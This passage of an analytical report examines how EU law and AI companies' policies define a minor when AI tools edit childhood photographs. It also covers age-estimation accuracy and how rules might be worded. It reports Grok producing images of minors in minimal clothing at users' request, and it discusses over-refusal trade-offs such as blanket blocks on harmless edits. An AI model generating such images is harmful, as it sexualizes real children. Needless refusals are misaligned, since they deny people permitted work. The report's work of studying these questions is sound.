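Article 5(8) also allows a state to exempt someone who makes and keeps a realistic image solely for private use, provided that there is no risk of dissemination and that the maker did not use material from the other categories. A clothed school portrait is not such material, but the Japanese designer's source photographs probably would be. The dissemination condition would be hard to meet with an online service, because the picture passes through a company's computers before it reaches the user.

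### Does the exception survive the new directive?

On 22 June 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement for the 2011 directive. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) lists "updated definitions" among its main points but does not give their wording, so it is not confirmed whether the replacement keeps the exception for adults who look like children.

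An earlier draft, *The draft Directive on combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation* (Council of the European Union, August 2024), gives some reason to think so. It kept the phrase "appearing to be a child" and the exception, which it moved to Article 5(9), and it kept "time of depiction" without explaining the phrase. It also replaced "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" and expanded the category of realistic images to include reproductions and representations.

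The private-use exception was more controversial. According to a footnote in the same draft, the Commission had proposed deleting it, many member states disagreed, and some opposed putting it back. The exception for adults who look like children has no such footnote, so it was apparently not in dispute at that stage. But almost two years of negotiation followed, and Parliament may have asked for changes.

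ECPAT International's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* said after the June agreement that technical work on the text would continue for months. *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, from the automated legislative tracker BILL, dates the responsible parliamentary committee's approval to 4 November. *EU voert strengere straffen in voor kindermisbruik*, a Dutch news report from Nieuws.nl, expected the full Parliament to vote in November or December and the member states to give final approval after that. Governments would then have three years to change their own laws, so the 2011 wording will probably matter for some time.

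The public accounts are more specific about AI tools. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British organisation that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, reports that the new directive covers designing, adapting and supplying AI systems built specifically to generate such material. The directive also requires states to punish possession of AI-generated material. Lenaers (2026), who led the negotiations for Parliament, writes in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* that possession had been a legal grey area in some countries. He says the offence concerning AI systems is aimed at those built or adapted for abuse, so it does not criminalise general-purpose AI.

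### What the AI Act bans

General-purpose systems come under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An amendment to the Act bans companies from offering AI systems in the EU for making non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to N1's *EU zabranio 'deepfake' pornografiju* (2026).

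TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* reports that systems with other uses need adequate safeguards, such as controls on prompts or ways to detect abuse. National product safety authorities enforce the ban and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Deutschlandfunk's *EU-Verbot von KI-Systemen für sexualisierte Deepfakes in Kraft* (2026) reports that the ban also covers chatbots that can produce sexualized deepfakes without the consent of the people shown.

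These reports distinguish intimate material that requires consent from child sexual abuse material, but none explains which age separates the two. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament responsible for the amendment, did not clarify this in his statement. He listed a schoolgirl, a colleague and a mother as people whom the apps undress "without consent", although a schoolgirl's consent would normally be irrelevant.

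If the AI Act follows the directive's definition of child sexual abuse material, depicted age will matter, because that definition includes people who only appear to be children. But under the exception in the directive's Article 5(7), one member state might exempt a sexual picture of a 25-year-old edited to look 14 while another punished it. Companies usually offer the same system in both countries, so a ban that applies across the EU market could hardly depend on each state's choice.

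The ban also applies to companies that supply AI systems and does not make each picture a separate offence. According to Deutschlandfunk, national law still governs punishment for making and sharing sexualized deepfakes, and the German government plans to make creating them a specific offence. A company could therefore break the AI Act by offering a system without safeguards, while a user who made a picture with it could face different rules in Germany than in France.

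## What do AI companies' rules say about age in edited photographs?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the video company Runway all ban sexual content involving minors, but none of these bans specifies when the person must be under 18. A ban on sexualizing "anyone under 18" can therefore be read in several ways when a photograph was taken in 2004 and the edit is requested in 2026. Some companies have made the question less important by blocking whole kinds of edits. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped users from editing any realistic picture that appeared to show a child, and in January 2026 xAI restricted edits involving real people in revealing clothing.

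### How the bans define a minor

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "sexualisation of anyone under 18". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", so a user cannot rely on a lower limit in local law. That phrase does not settle which date to use when working out the person's age.

The other companies' bans are shorter. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content related to "child sexual abuse or exploitation". xAI's policy, which now carries the name SpaceXSI, prohibits "sexualizing or exploiting children". Runway, which makes image and video generators, bans content that depicts, facilitates or promotes child sexual abuse or "the sexualization of children", according to McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026).

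The table compares these bans. It does not cover Meta.

| Company and date of the rule | Who is a minor? | Actual or apparent age? | Date for that age? | Source photographs or altered images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Anyone under 18 | Not specified | None | Covers CSAM with AI-generated parts, but does not mention source photographs |
| Anthropic, no date given | Anyone under 18, in every country | Not specified | None | Covers AI-generated CSAM, but does not mention source photographs |
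| Google, 17 December 2024 | No age in the ban | Not in the ban | Not in the ban | Not in the ban |
| xAI, 2026 version | "Children", with no age in the ban | Not in the ban | Not in the ban | A separate ban covers altering a real person's image |
| Runway, 8 May 2026 | "Children", with no age in the ban | Not in the ban | Not in the ban | Not in the ban |

For Google, xAI and Runway, the table describes only the wording of the bans. A definition elsewhere in a company's terms could specify an age.

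*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) described OpenAI's ban on "sexualizing anyone under 18 years old". OpenAI revised its policy in October 2026, partly to clarify its protections for children and teenagers. It kept the age limit but still did not specify whether age is measured when the photograph was taken or when it is edited. The drafters may never have thought about old photographs, since the choice of date makes no difference for a picture taken this week.

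Anthropic's policy bans sexualizing minors "in fictional settings" too. A fictional character has no date of birth, so "minor" in that policy must sometimes refer to the age shown in the story or picture. That doesn't necessarily mean a real woman of 36 counts as a minor when a picture makes her look 14, although a company could reasonably apply the ban that way.

### What could "anyone under 18" mean for a childhood photograph?

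Suppose a policy bans sexual content involving "anyone under 18", and someone asks an image editor to sexualize a 2004 school portrait of a woman who is now 36. The outcome depends on whether the policy means her age in the original photo, her age now, or how old she looks in the edited image.

| "Under 18" refers to | Output in which she looks 14 | Output in which she looks 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Her age on the day of the request | Ban does not apply | Ban does not apply |
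| Her age in the source photograph | Ban applies | Ban applies |
| How old she looks in the output | Ban applies | Ban does not apply |

A user who wanted the edit could argue that the woman's age at the time of the request should count, because the content would involve a living person who is now 36. On this reading, the company's rules for adults would still protect her from strangers, since OpenAI, for example, separately bans "non-consensual intimate content". But those rules would not give the company a reason to refuse if she made the request herself.

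The more natural reading is that the content involves the girl in the photograph, who was 14. Someone showing a friend the school portrait would call it a picture of a child, even if the woman, now grown, were standing beside them. OpenAI's policy also bans "sexualizing children", a phrase that fits a sexualized edit of the portrait.

A policy that refers to content gives some support for using the age shown in the picture. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has used the phrase "sexual content involving minors" (quoted in Wilkins, *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*). A moderator applying that phrase to an output would check whether the picture shows a minor. The company's usage policy instead refers to the sexualisation of "anyone", which directs attention to the person.

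The separate ban on CSAM may settle part of the problem. OpenAI's policy doesn't define the term, but the company reports apparent CSAM to the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which also received xAI's report about Jane Doe 4. If the term means roughly what it does in U.S. federal law, a recognisable woman photographed at 14 counts as a minor however old she is now. A sexually explicit edit of that photograph would then break the policy even if "anyone under 18" referred to her age today. The ambiguity in that phrase matters more for edits that are suggestive but not explicit, such as the bikini picture St. Clair describes.

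A few more words would remove the doubt:

- "at the time of the request" would make her current age decisive.
- "including anyone who was under 18 in a photograph used to make the content" would cover every sexual edit of the 2004 portrait.
- "or who appears to be under 18 in the result" would also cover an adult's photograph that somebody edits to make her look 14.

A policy could include both of the last two phrases, because neither contradicts the other.

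Which age a company counts also affects whether it reports a user after refusing a request. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it bans any user who tries to generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center. If the 36-year-old asked for an explicit edit of her own portrait, a company that counted her age in the photograph might report her, but one that counted her current age would have no such reason to, even if it declined to make the picture.

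### How xAI's restriction avoids the question of age

Bloomberg reported on 2 January 2026 that Grok had posted pictures of minors in minimal clothing on X in response to users' requests. The pictures, which the company later took down, apparently broke xAI's ban on sexualizing children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Grok produced them even though the ban was already in place, so the problem was not an unclear definition.

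On 14 January the company announced technical measures to stop people from using Grok's account on X to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The measures applied to everyone on X, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Press coverage of St. Clair's lawsuit said the restriction applied only in places where such pictures are illegal, but the sentence Bloomberg quotes has no such limit.

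To apply this rule, a system needs to recognise a real person and revealing clothing, but not anyone's age. If the rule had been in place and had worked when users allegedly asked for the bikini picture of St. Clair, Grok would have refused whether the company treated her as the 14-year-old in the photograph or as an adult. It would also refuse the 36-year-old, even if she proved her age and consented.

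The rule is less clear about edits unrelated to undressing. "Images of real people in revealing clothing" could describe the output, the source photograph or both. The complaints about Grok concerned people whose clothes it had removed or replaced, so the company presumably meant the output. But if the words also cover the source photograph, the rule would require Grok to refuse to repair a scratch on a 1980s snapshot of a family in swimsuits.

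Several other edits remain open:

- The announcement mentions clothing, so it does not clearly cover a fully dressed girl in a sexual pose.
- It does not address de-ageing, and an ordinary portrait edited to make a woman look 14 would not involve revealing clothing.
- The quoted sentence names only the Grok account, so it does not establish what happened to requests made elsewhere.

xAI's later policy is broader. An earlier version from xAI banned depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The version under the new name keeps that ban and adds "undressing or nudifying real persons", as well as altering someone's image to put them in an intimate or sexual context. This addition could cover the dressed girl in a sexual pose, again without requiring anyone to determine her age.

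However, the new ban is ambiguous about consent. SpaceXSI lists undressing as one way to violate a person's privacy or right to publicity. The 36-year-old could argue that editing her own photograph doesn't violate her own privacy. The company could answer that the policy treats every such edit as a violation. If her argument succeeded, the company would have to rely on its ban on sexualizing children, which would raise the question of her age again.

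Anthropic's general ban on sexually explicit content also applies to adults and children alike. It lists sex acts, fetishes and erotic chats. A suggestive picture might fall outside that list, so whether it is allowed could still depend on the ban on sexualizing minors, and therefore on age.

### Have companies blocked all edits of children's photographs?

When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, it announced that users would not be able to edit uploaded images of "photorealistic children". The rule appeared in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI also promised to consider whether it could safely allow such edits later.

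To enforce the rule, OpenAI built a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier examined each upload and gave it one of three labels:

- no photorealistic person
- photorealistic adult
- photorealistic child

OpenAI's classifier was supposed to label a photograph as a child if it showed both an adult and a child. OpenAI also set the classifier to choose that label in borderline cases, and acknowledged that it might wrongly flag some younger-looking adults.

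The rule therefore depended on how old the person looked in the source photograph. If the classifier worked, it would have labelled the person in the 2004 portrait a child, and the system would have refused any edit, even though she was now 36 and the requested output showed her at 25. The company would not have needed to know the photograph's date.

The same rule would have stopped her from repairing a scratch or adding colour. The company still allowed users to generate realistic pictures of children who did not come from an uploaded photograph, subject to its other safety rules, so the restriction was about altering pictures of real children.

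*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's model behaviour lead, gives a general reason for such caution. The company chose to "play it safe" in decisions involving younger users and adopted stronger protections for people under 18. The essay gives no specific argument for refusing to colourise a school portrait.

One practical argument for blocking all edits of children's photographs is that companies have little room to test a narrower rule. According to OpenAI, U.S. law makes it illegal to test AI models with CSAM, even simulated material. A company that allowed harmless edits would need to know how often its system failed to recognise harmful ones, and it could not try to produce the illegal pictures to find out. Blocking all edits reduces the need for that test, but it also blocks people who want harmless ones.

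OpenAI's results show the trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals, although they cover many subjects besides children. The company compared two versions of its safeguards on requests collected from outside testers. Adding refusals by the chat model reduced the share of cases with a prohibited output from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests that were wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

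### What changed after March 2025?

The clearest case of a company relaxing its limits was OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office published a letter about intimate deepfakes in which OpenAI explained that only some users could initially upload pictures of people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* restricted uploads that showed any photorealistic person, adult or child, so the company did not need to decide how old the person was.

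In March 2026 OpenAI began to let people make videos from photographs of family and friends, saying it wanted to allow more "creative expression and connection". According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users had to attest that they had the rights to the photographs and the consent of the people shown. Pictures of "kids and young-looking persons" received stricter moderation, but OpenAI did not announce a complete block on them.

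The phrase "young-looking persons" expressly includes apparent age. A woman of 36 who uploaded her own school portrait would have faced the stricter checks because she looked young in it. A woman of 22 who looked 16 in a recent photograph could have faced them too. But OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on 26 April, about a month after announcing the change.

Asking users to attest that they have consent does not solve the problem on its own. A stepfather like the one in Jane Doe 4's allegations could lie, and even honest users can find the question hard to answer for old photographs. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing pictures of any real individual without that person's "explicit consent". Taken literally, this would prevent someone from restoring a portrait of a great-grandmother who died decades ago.

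It is less clear whether OpenAI's restriction on still photographs still applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes additional evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors. It neither repeats the 2025 restriction nor announces its end. The same is true of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September. Users therefore cannot tell from these documents whether ChatGPT should still refuse to repair a photograph of a child.

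According to the September card, OpenAI now analyses the uploaded picture and the written request together to look for malicious edits. The 2025 classifier looked only at the picture. Checking both could let OpenAI allow repairs to a child's portrait while still refusing requests to sexualize it. That is a plausible reason to relax the restriction, but the company does not say it has done so.

The published test results do not show how well the new check handles childhood photographs. In tests with requests designed to produce prohibited sexual images, the main Images 2.5 model let 0.52% through, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results do not separate images of minors from images of adults.

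### Different answers from Adobe and Google

Adobe appears to have barred edits to images of children in at least one tool. FlexAce (2025), the forum user who posted *What User Guidelines Have I Violated?*, had asked the tool to animate a balloon in a picture that included children. A community manager replied that nobody could currently use the tool to edit images of children "under any circumstances". She accepted that the request was innocent but cited safety.

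That reply is weaker evidence than a published policy, since a volunteer in another thread has the same "Community Manager" label and says he is not an Adobe employee. In that thread, *User guidelines AI needs a big tweak*, KeenEyeD (2026) wanted to make a video from storybook pictures. The volunteer replied that users could generate pictures of children but could not use them as starting frames for video. He said Adobe had not given its reasons, but suggested that it wanted to prevent sexual abuse, harassment and the use of children's likenesses without valid consent.

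KeenEyeD's experience did not quite match that explanation. One of his later storybook pictures also contained children, yet it worked as the start of a video. He suspected that the system had refused the earlier picture because it combined children and fire. His pictures were cartoons, so they do not show how Adobe treats photographs of real children, but his experience suggests that users have trouble working out the rule from refusals alone.

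Google seems to permit some edits of real children's photographs. In *Content policy clarification*, Julie asked on the company's developer forum about a service that would turn children's photographs into superhero illustrations with their parents' consent. She had tried 24 edits with pictures of her own children, and the system had blocked none. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that non-sexual, non-photorealistic illustrations would generally comply if users held the rights to the photographs, and that Google applies extra safety filters where necessary. The reply did not address realistic edits, such as repairing or colourising a school portrait.

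## How can a system judge how old someone was in a photograph?

A company that decides to protect everyone who was under 18 in a source photograph has to work out which photographs those are, often from only the picture and the written request. The best programs for estimating age from a face are now wrong by a little over two years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a child of 10 from a woman of 30, but not a girl of 17 from a woman of 19. A system needs both the person's date of birth and the date of the photograph to calculate their exact age in it, and it rarely has both.

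### What evidence might a system have?

| Evidence | Which age it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Face in the source photograph | Age at capture | Some people look older or younger than they are |
| Setting, such as a classroom | Age at capture | Teachers appear in classrooms too |
| File date | Age at capture, if the system also has a birth date | It may be the date of a scan |
| Caption | Age at capture, if it gives an age or a year | It may be wrong, or about somebody else in the picture |
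| User's statement | Any of the three | The system usually cannot confirm it |
| Birth date | Age at edit, and age at capture if the photograph has a reliable date | It must belong to the person in the picture |
| Face in the output | Depicted age | It may differ from the face in the source photograph |

A system can calculate a person's age at the time of the edit from their birth date and today's date. An identity document can supply the birth date, but only for its owner, who may not be the person in the picture.

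A system can't reliably calculate someone's age in a photograph from their birth date and the date stored with the file, because a scanner may have created the file decades after the photograph was taken. Suppose a woman born in early 1971 posed for a picture in the summer of 1985, when she was 14, and someone scanned the print in the summer of 2024. A system that mistakes the scan date for the date of the photograph will calculate that she was 53 in it.

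That mistake is easy to catch, since nobody would take the girl in the picture for 53. A shorter delay before scanning is harder to notice. If the person born in March 1990 posed for a photograph in June 2006 and someone scanned the print in June 2009, the calculation gives 19 instead of 16, and many faces could pass for either age.

File dates are more reliable as evidence that someone was a minor than as evidence that they were an adult. A scan cannot be older than the photograph, so if the device's clock was right, the person was no older in the photograph than on the file date. Someone whose birth date and file date give an age of 15 was 15 or younger in the photograph, while someone whose dates give 19 could have been any age up to 19.

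An honest caption or statement about someone's age can still be wrong. Many adults could not say whether they were 17 or 18 in a holiday snapshot, and a relative who labels an album 30 years later may be guessing.

### How does a program estimate age from a face?

An age estimation program takes a picture of a face and returns an age in years. Developers train the program, typically a neural network, on photographs of people whose ages they know. The network estimates the age in each photograph, and the training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can use the patterns it has learned to estimate the ages of people who were not in the training photographs.

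A program can estimate someone's age from a single picture without knowing who they are. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two pictures to see whether they show the same person, as Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. Their report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests such programs. Of the 33 programs in the report's August 2025 edition, nine returned ages in whole years and the others could return fractions. The decimal in an estimate such as 21.4 does not indicate how large the error may be.

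The system estimates a person's apparent age, which can be years off their actual age when the photograph was taken, even if most viewers would have guessed the same.

Some people look older than they are in picture after picture. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues could not explain why some programs overestimated his age in almost every one, often by about five years. Averaging the estimates from several photographs would not correct this, because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. A photograph of the same person at a known age might help by showing how far the program misjudges that face. NIST's evaluation includes a test of programs that are given such a photograph.

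### How accurate are the best programs?

NIST runs each program on four sets of official photographs, about 11 million in total, all with recorded ages. It describes the sets as visa photographs from US consulates in Mexico, police booking photographs, application photographs from US immigration offices, and webcam pictures from US border crossings.

The main measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimate and the true age. NIST last updated its results on 6 November 2026. The table gives the lowest errors on about 6.2 million visa photographs, according to *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

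| Age of the people photographed | Lowest mean absolute error | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.3 years | ROC |
| 12 and under | 0.91 years | Rigrai |
| 13 to 17 | 1.45 years | Innovatrics |
| 18 to 64 | 2.6 years | ROC |
| 65 and over | 3.0 years | Onfido |

ROC's program came within three years of the true age for 71% of the photographs. In 2014, the best program that NIST tested was off by an average of 4.3 years and came within five years for only 67%.

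The results for children are encouraging, but the figure for those under 14 comes entirely from visa applicants in Mexico, because the other three sets contain nobody that young.

Mean absolute error also ignores direction. Judging a 17-year-old to be 14 and judging her to be 20 are both three-year errors, but only the second classifies a minor as an adult. In August 2026, Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* found that programs broadly tended to overestimate younger people's ages and underestimate older people's. Two of the most accurate programs, from ROC and Yoti, clearly overestimated teenagers' ages. A system that relied on either would therefore make more of its errors in the direction that leaves minors unprotected.

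### How often does a program take a minor for an adult?

Because age estimates are uncertain, a service can set a threshold above the legal limit. British shops commonly ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. NIST tests the same policy by measuring the share of people under 18 whom a program judges to be 25 or older, which it calls the false positive rate.

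Intellicheck's program had the lowest rates on border photographs in November, at 0.2% for males and 0.3% for females, according to Biometric Update. Shufti's newest program had a rate of more than 10% for females. Of the 61 programs, only one, from Idemia, stayed below 1% for both sexes on every type of photograph, at both the British and American drinking ages.

Those rates combine all minors in the test, but a 14-year-old is much less likely than a 17-year-old to pass for 25. The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues gives the results by exact age. The table shows results on application photographs for three of the 33 programs, including the one with the highest rates.

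| Developer | Aged 14, judged 25 or older | Aged 16, judged 25 or older | Aged 17, judged 25 or older | Aged 17, judged 28 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

Newer programs have since replaced some of these, but the differences between programs matter more than their ranking. A threshold of 25 gives strong protection with one program and very little with another, so a company that announces only its threshold tells the public little about how strong its protection is.

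### How do errors differ by sex and region of birth?

Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, comparing people born in East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and South-East Asia. Most programs mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys. Yoti's program, for example, judged 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or older, compared with 2% of boys.

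Region of birth can affect age estimates more than sex does. A June 2025 program from Innovatrics judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but only 1.4% of those born in East Asia. Its overall error was among the lowest in the evaluation, so a program that is accurate on average can still be less accurate for some groups than others.

The programs also overestimate the ages of some adults. Biometric Update reports that, on application photographs with a threshold of 25, they passed on average 51% of 24-year-old women born in Eastern Europe and 70% of 24-year-old men born in East Africa. Overestimating age leaves some minors unprotected, but it also prevents some adults from being wrongly refused.

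Newer programs have narrowed these gaps. Innovatrics had the most even results in November, but its average error still differed by two years between the groups it judged oldest and youngest relative to their true ages.

### Do these results apply to old photographs?

An old family photograph, which may be a faded print, a black-and-white portrait or a small face in a group, is unlike most of the images in NIST's tests. The closest match in the four datasets is a minority of the visa images that are photographs of paper photographs, but the published error for the visa set does not separate these from direct captures. NIST does not mention black-and-white or restored pictures in its descriptions of the datasets.

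Yoti's own results show how much the type of picture can matter. On selfies, its program judged 0.04% of people aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. An earlier version made the same error with several per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds in NIST's application photographs. According to Biometric Update, Yoti trains its programs mainly on close-cropped selfies and cautions that results are directly comparable only when image conditions are similar. Improvements to the program and the different mix of ages may also explain some of the gap, but a company that edits old photographs can't assume that either figure holds for a print from 1985.

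Restoration software can add detail that wasn't in the scan, such as skin texture and the edges of facial features. An age estimate may depend on these details, so a system should also check the unrestored scan if it is available.

### How large should the safety margin be?

Suppose a program estimates that the person in a source photograph is 21, and the system has no other information about the person's age. The program's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years, and it does not tend to guess too high or too low. This example does not describe any particular program.

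The limit of 18 is 3 years, or one standard deviation, below the estimate of 21. About 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the chance that the person was under 18 is about 16%. If the program had estimated 25, the gap would be 7 years, or 2.33 standard deviations, and the chance would be about 1%.

A threshold of 25 therefore gives a seven-year safety margin. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how different thresholds would affect people aged exactly 17, 22 and 30 in their photographs.

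| Threshold | Chance that the 17-year-old passes as an adult | Chance that the 22-year-old is wrongly refused | Chance that the 30-year-old is wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 98% | 25% |

Raising the threshold from 21 to 25 removes most of the danger for the 17-year-old, but the system then refuses most 22-year-olds. Raising it again to 28 protects her little more, and the system then also refuses a quarter of 30-year-olds. The measured results show the same trade-off. In the August 2025 edition, Regula's program put 12.6% of adults below a threshold of 25 and 19% below a threshold of 28, weighting every age from 18 to 71 equally.

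An adult wrongly refused by a shop can show identification, but this does not work well for an old photograph, because a passport shows the person's date of birth but not the date of the picture. Some adults will be unable to prove that they were 22 in the photograph.

Group photographs increase the number of wrongful refusals. If a system treats a picture as showing a child whenever it estimates that any face is under 25, a photograph of five people aged 30 has about a 22% chance of being wrongly refused, assuming errors are independent. OpenAI's 2025 classifier followed a similar rule.

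#### Where the bell curve is too optimistic

The assumed spread, a standard deviation of 3 years, is realistic for a good program. If the errors are normally distributed, this spread gives a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years. Several programs in the 2025 edition had mean absolute errors between 2.2 and 2.6 years on application photographs of people aged 18 to 24.

However, large errors were more common than the curve predicts. Under the assumptions, even someone a day short of 18 has only about a 1% chance of passing a threshold of 25, but the best program in that edition let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds, averaged across the NIST groups. The example is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting a real threshold, which should be based on tests with the kind of photograph the service receives.

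Even a small bias can greatly increase errors. If the program overestimates one group by two years, a 17-year-old in that group has about a 2.3% chance of passing a threshold of 25, six times the figure in the table. A company that wants the same protection for every group should set its threshold for the group with the highest error rate and accept more refusals of adults in the other groups.

#### Other evidence can change the answer

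The 16% figure was calculated as if every age were equally likely before the program analyzed the face. Suppose instead that the photograph shows a classroom, and the person must be either a pupil of 17 or a teacher of 25. An estimate of 21 is four years from both, so it favors neither. If nine in ten people in such photographs are pupils, the chance that this person was a minor is 90%.

A system that considered only the face would badly underestimate the risk in this case. Setting and captions can therefore help more than a slightly better age estimator, particularly for teenagers, whose faces are the hardest to classify correctly as under or over 18.

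### Why do source and output checks answer different questions?

A program can estimate age at capture from the source photograph, depicted age from the output, or both. The table shows what a perfectly accurate program would return for four edits of photographs of the person born in March 1990.

| Source photograph | Edit | Source check | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004, aged 14 | Colours corrected | 14 | 14 |
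| June 2004, aged 14 | Face made to look 25 | 14 | 25 |
| June 2015, aged 25 | Colours corrected | 25 | 25 |
| June 2015, aged 25 | Face made to look 14 | 25 | 14 |

The output check returns 25 for one edit of the 2004 photograph and for one edit of the 2015 photograph. If the two outputs show the same face, the program cannot tell which one was made from a picture of a 14-year-old. Better training would not help, because the edit has removed the visible evidence of her age when the photograph was taken. The system needs the source photograph or a record of her age in it.

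A source check has the opposite limitation, because it correctly finds an adult in the 2015 photograph but cannot detect that the output will show a girl of 14. Neither check gives the person's age at edit, which is 36 in June 2026 however old the two faces look.

A system can check the source photograph before it generates anything, but it can check the output only after the image exists. A service that checks only the output may therefore create a sexual image of a child before blocking it.

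The accuracy of an output check is also harder to measure, because an edited face has no true age to compare with the estimate, as a photograph from 2004 does. A researcher would have to compare the program's estimate with the judgements of human viewers, which are also closer to the question in the English impression tests. NIST's error rates come from official photographs of real people whose ages are on record, so they do not show how well a program judges edited faces.

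Running both checks covers both questions but wrongly refuses more adults. If an edit to a 30-year-old's photograph leaves her apparent age unchanged and the threshold is 25, each check has a 5% chance of failing her under the earlier assumptions. Because both checks assess nearly the same face, they will often make the same mistake. The chance that at least one fails her is between 5%, if they always agree, and about 9%, if their errors are independent.

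## Which rule gives a definite answer in every case?

The most workable rule counts a person as a minor if they were under 18 in the source photograph or look under 18 in the output. It gives an answer for every combination of ages and doesn't depend on the person's age on the day of the edit. It still needs extra wording to cover people who have died, edits that use several source photographs, edits of earlier edits, and photographs with unknown dates. If it applies only to sexualized edits, people can still repair and colourise their family pictures.

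### Six combinations of ages

Each of the three ages can be under 18 or not, which makes eight combinations. Two are impossible, because nobody can be an adult in a photograph and a minor when someone edits it later. The table gives an example of each of the other six, all edited in June 2026. The girl in the first two rows is still 14 then, and the woman in the other four was born in March 1990.

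| Source photograph | How old she looks in the output | Under 18 at capture? | Under 18 at edit? | Depicted as under 18? | Any of the three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, aged 14 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May 2026, aged 14 | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| June 2004, aged 14 | 14 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2004, aged 14 | 25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| June 2015, aged 25 | 14 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
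| June 2015, aged 25 | 25 | No | No | No | No |

For a rule based on a single age, the answer is in that age's column. The last column shows a fourth rule, which treats the person as a minor if any of the three ages is under 18. A "no" means only that the rules for minors do not apply, but a sexual picture of an adult still requires consent.

All four rules give a definite answer in every row, but they miss different pictures and refuse different adults.

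| Rule | Real children's photographs it misses | Childlike outputs it misses | Adults it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at capture alone | None | The woman photographed at 25 and made to look 14 | The 36-year-old, for any edit of her 2004 photograph |
| Age at edit alone | The 2004 photograph, in both edits | Both outputs in which the 36-year-old looks 14 | None |
| Depicted age alone | The 2026 and 2004 photographs, when the girl is made to look 25 | None | The 36-year-old when she looks 14, and adults who look young for their age |
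| Any of the three | None | None | The 36-year-old in every row but the last, and adults who look young for their age |

The pictured person's age at the time of the edit is easy to calculate from an identity document, but a rule based on it alone would let an editor wait until the girl in a school portrait turned 18 and then edit the picture.

A rule based only on depicted age does not cover a girl who is 14 now if the edited picture makes her look 25. This is a serious gap, because her classmates may recognise her. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* describes a similar English case, R v Jaycock (2024), in which a man was convicted of possessing indecent pseudo-photographs of children for pictures that combined children's faces with the bodies of adults engaged in sexual activity. The case does not settle what happens when an editor ages the face too, because the faces in those pictures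 were still children's and the appeal concerned only his sentence.

A rule based on age at capture alone misses only one case, the woman photographed at 25 and edited to look 14. That edit does not use a child's photograph, so leaving it out wrongs no particular child. But people who find the picture cannot tell it from one made from the 2004 photograph, so a service has good reason to refuse that edit too.

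### Does age at edit add anything?

A rule that counts someone as a minor if they were under 18 either when the photo was taken or when it was edited misses no minors, but the second check is redundant. Anyone under 18 at the time of the edit was also under 18 when the photo was taken, so age at capture alone gives the same result.

The girl in the May 2026 photograph was 14 when it was taken, and that is enough to decide the case. The rule doesn't need an extra condition about her current age, even if an editor makes her look 25 and a check of the output finds an adult.

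Age at edit could change the result only if a company used it to narrow the rule. Suppose the company wanted to allow the sexualized edit that makes the woman in the 2004 photograph look 25, because she is now 36 and the output does not look like a child. The service would receive a picture of a girl of about 14 and a request to make her look 25, and a request about a girl who is 14 now could look exactly the same. Only age at edit distinguishes the two requests, and the service usually has to rely on the user for that information. If it accepts a false age, it makes a sexual picture of someone who is still a child.

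A person's current age can still be useful as evidence, because someone who is 16 today was 16 or younger in any undated photograph.

### Wording for the hard cases

A company could write the rule for sexualized edits like this:

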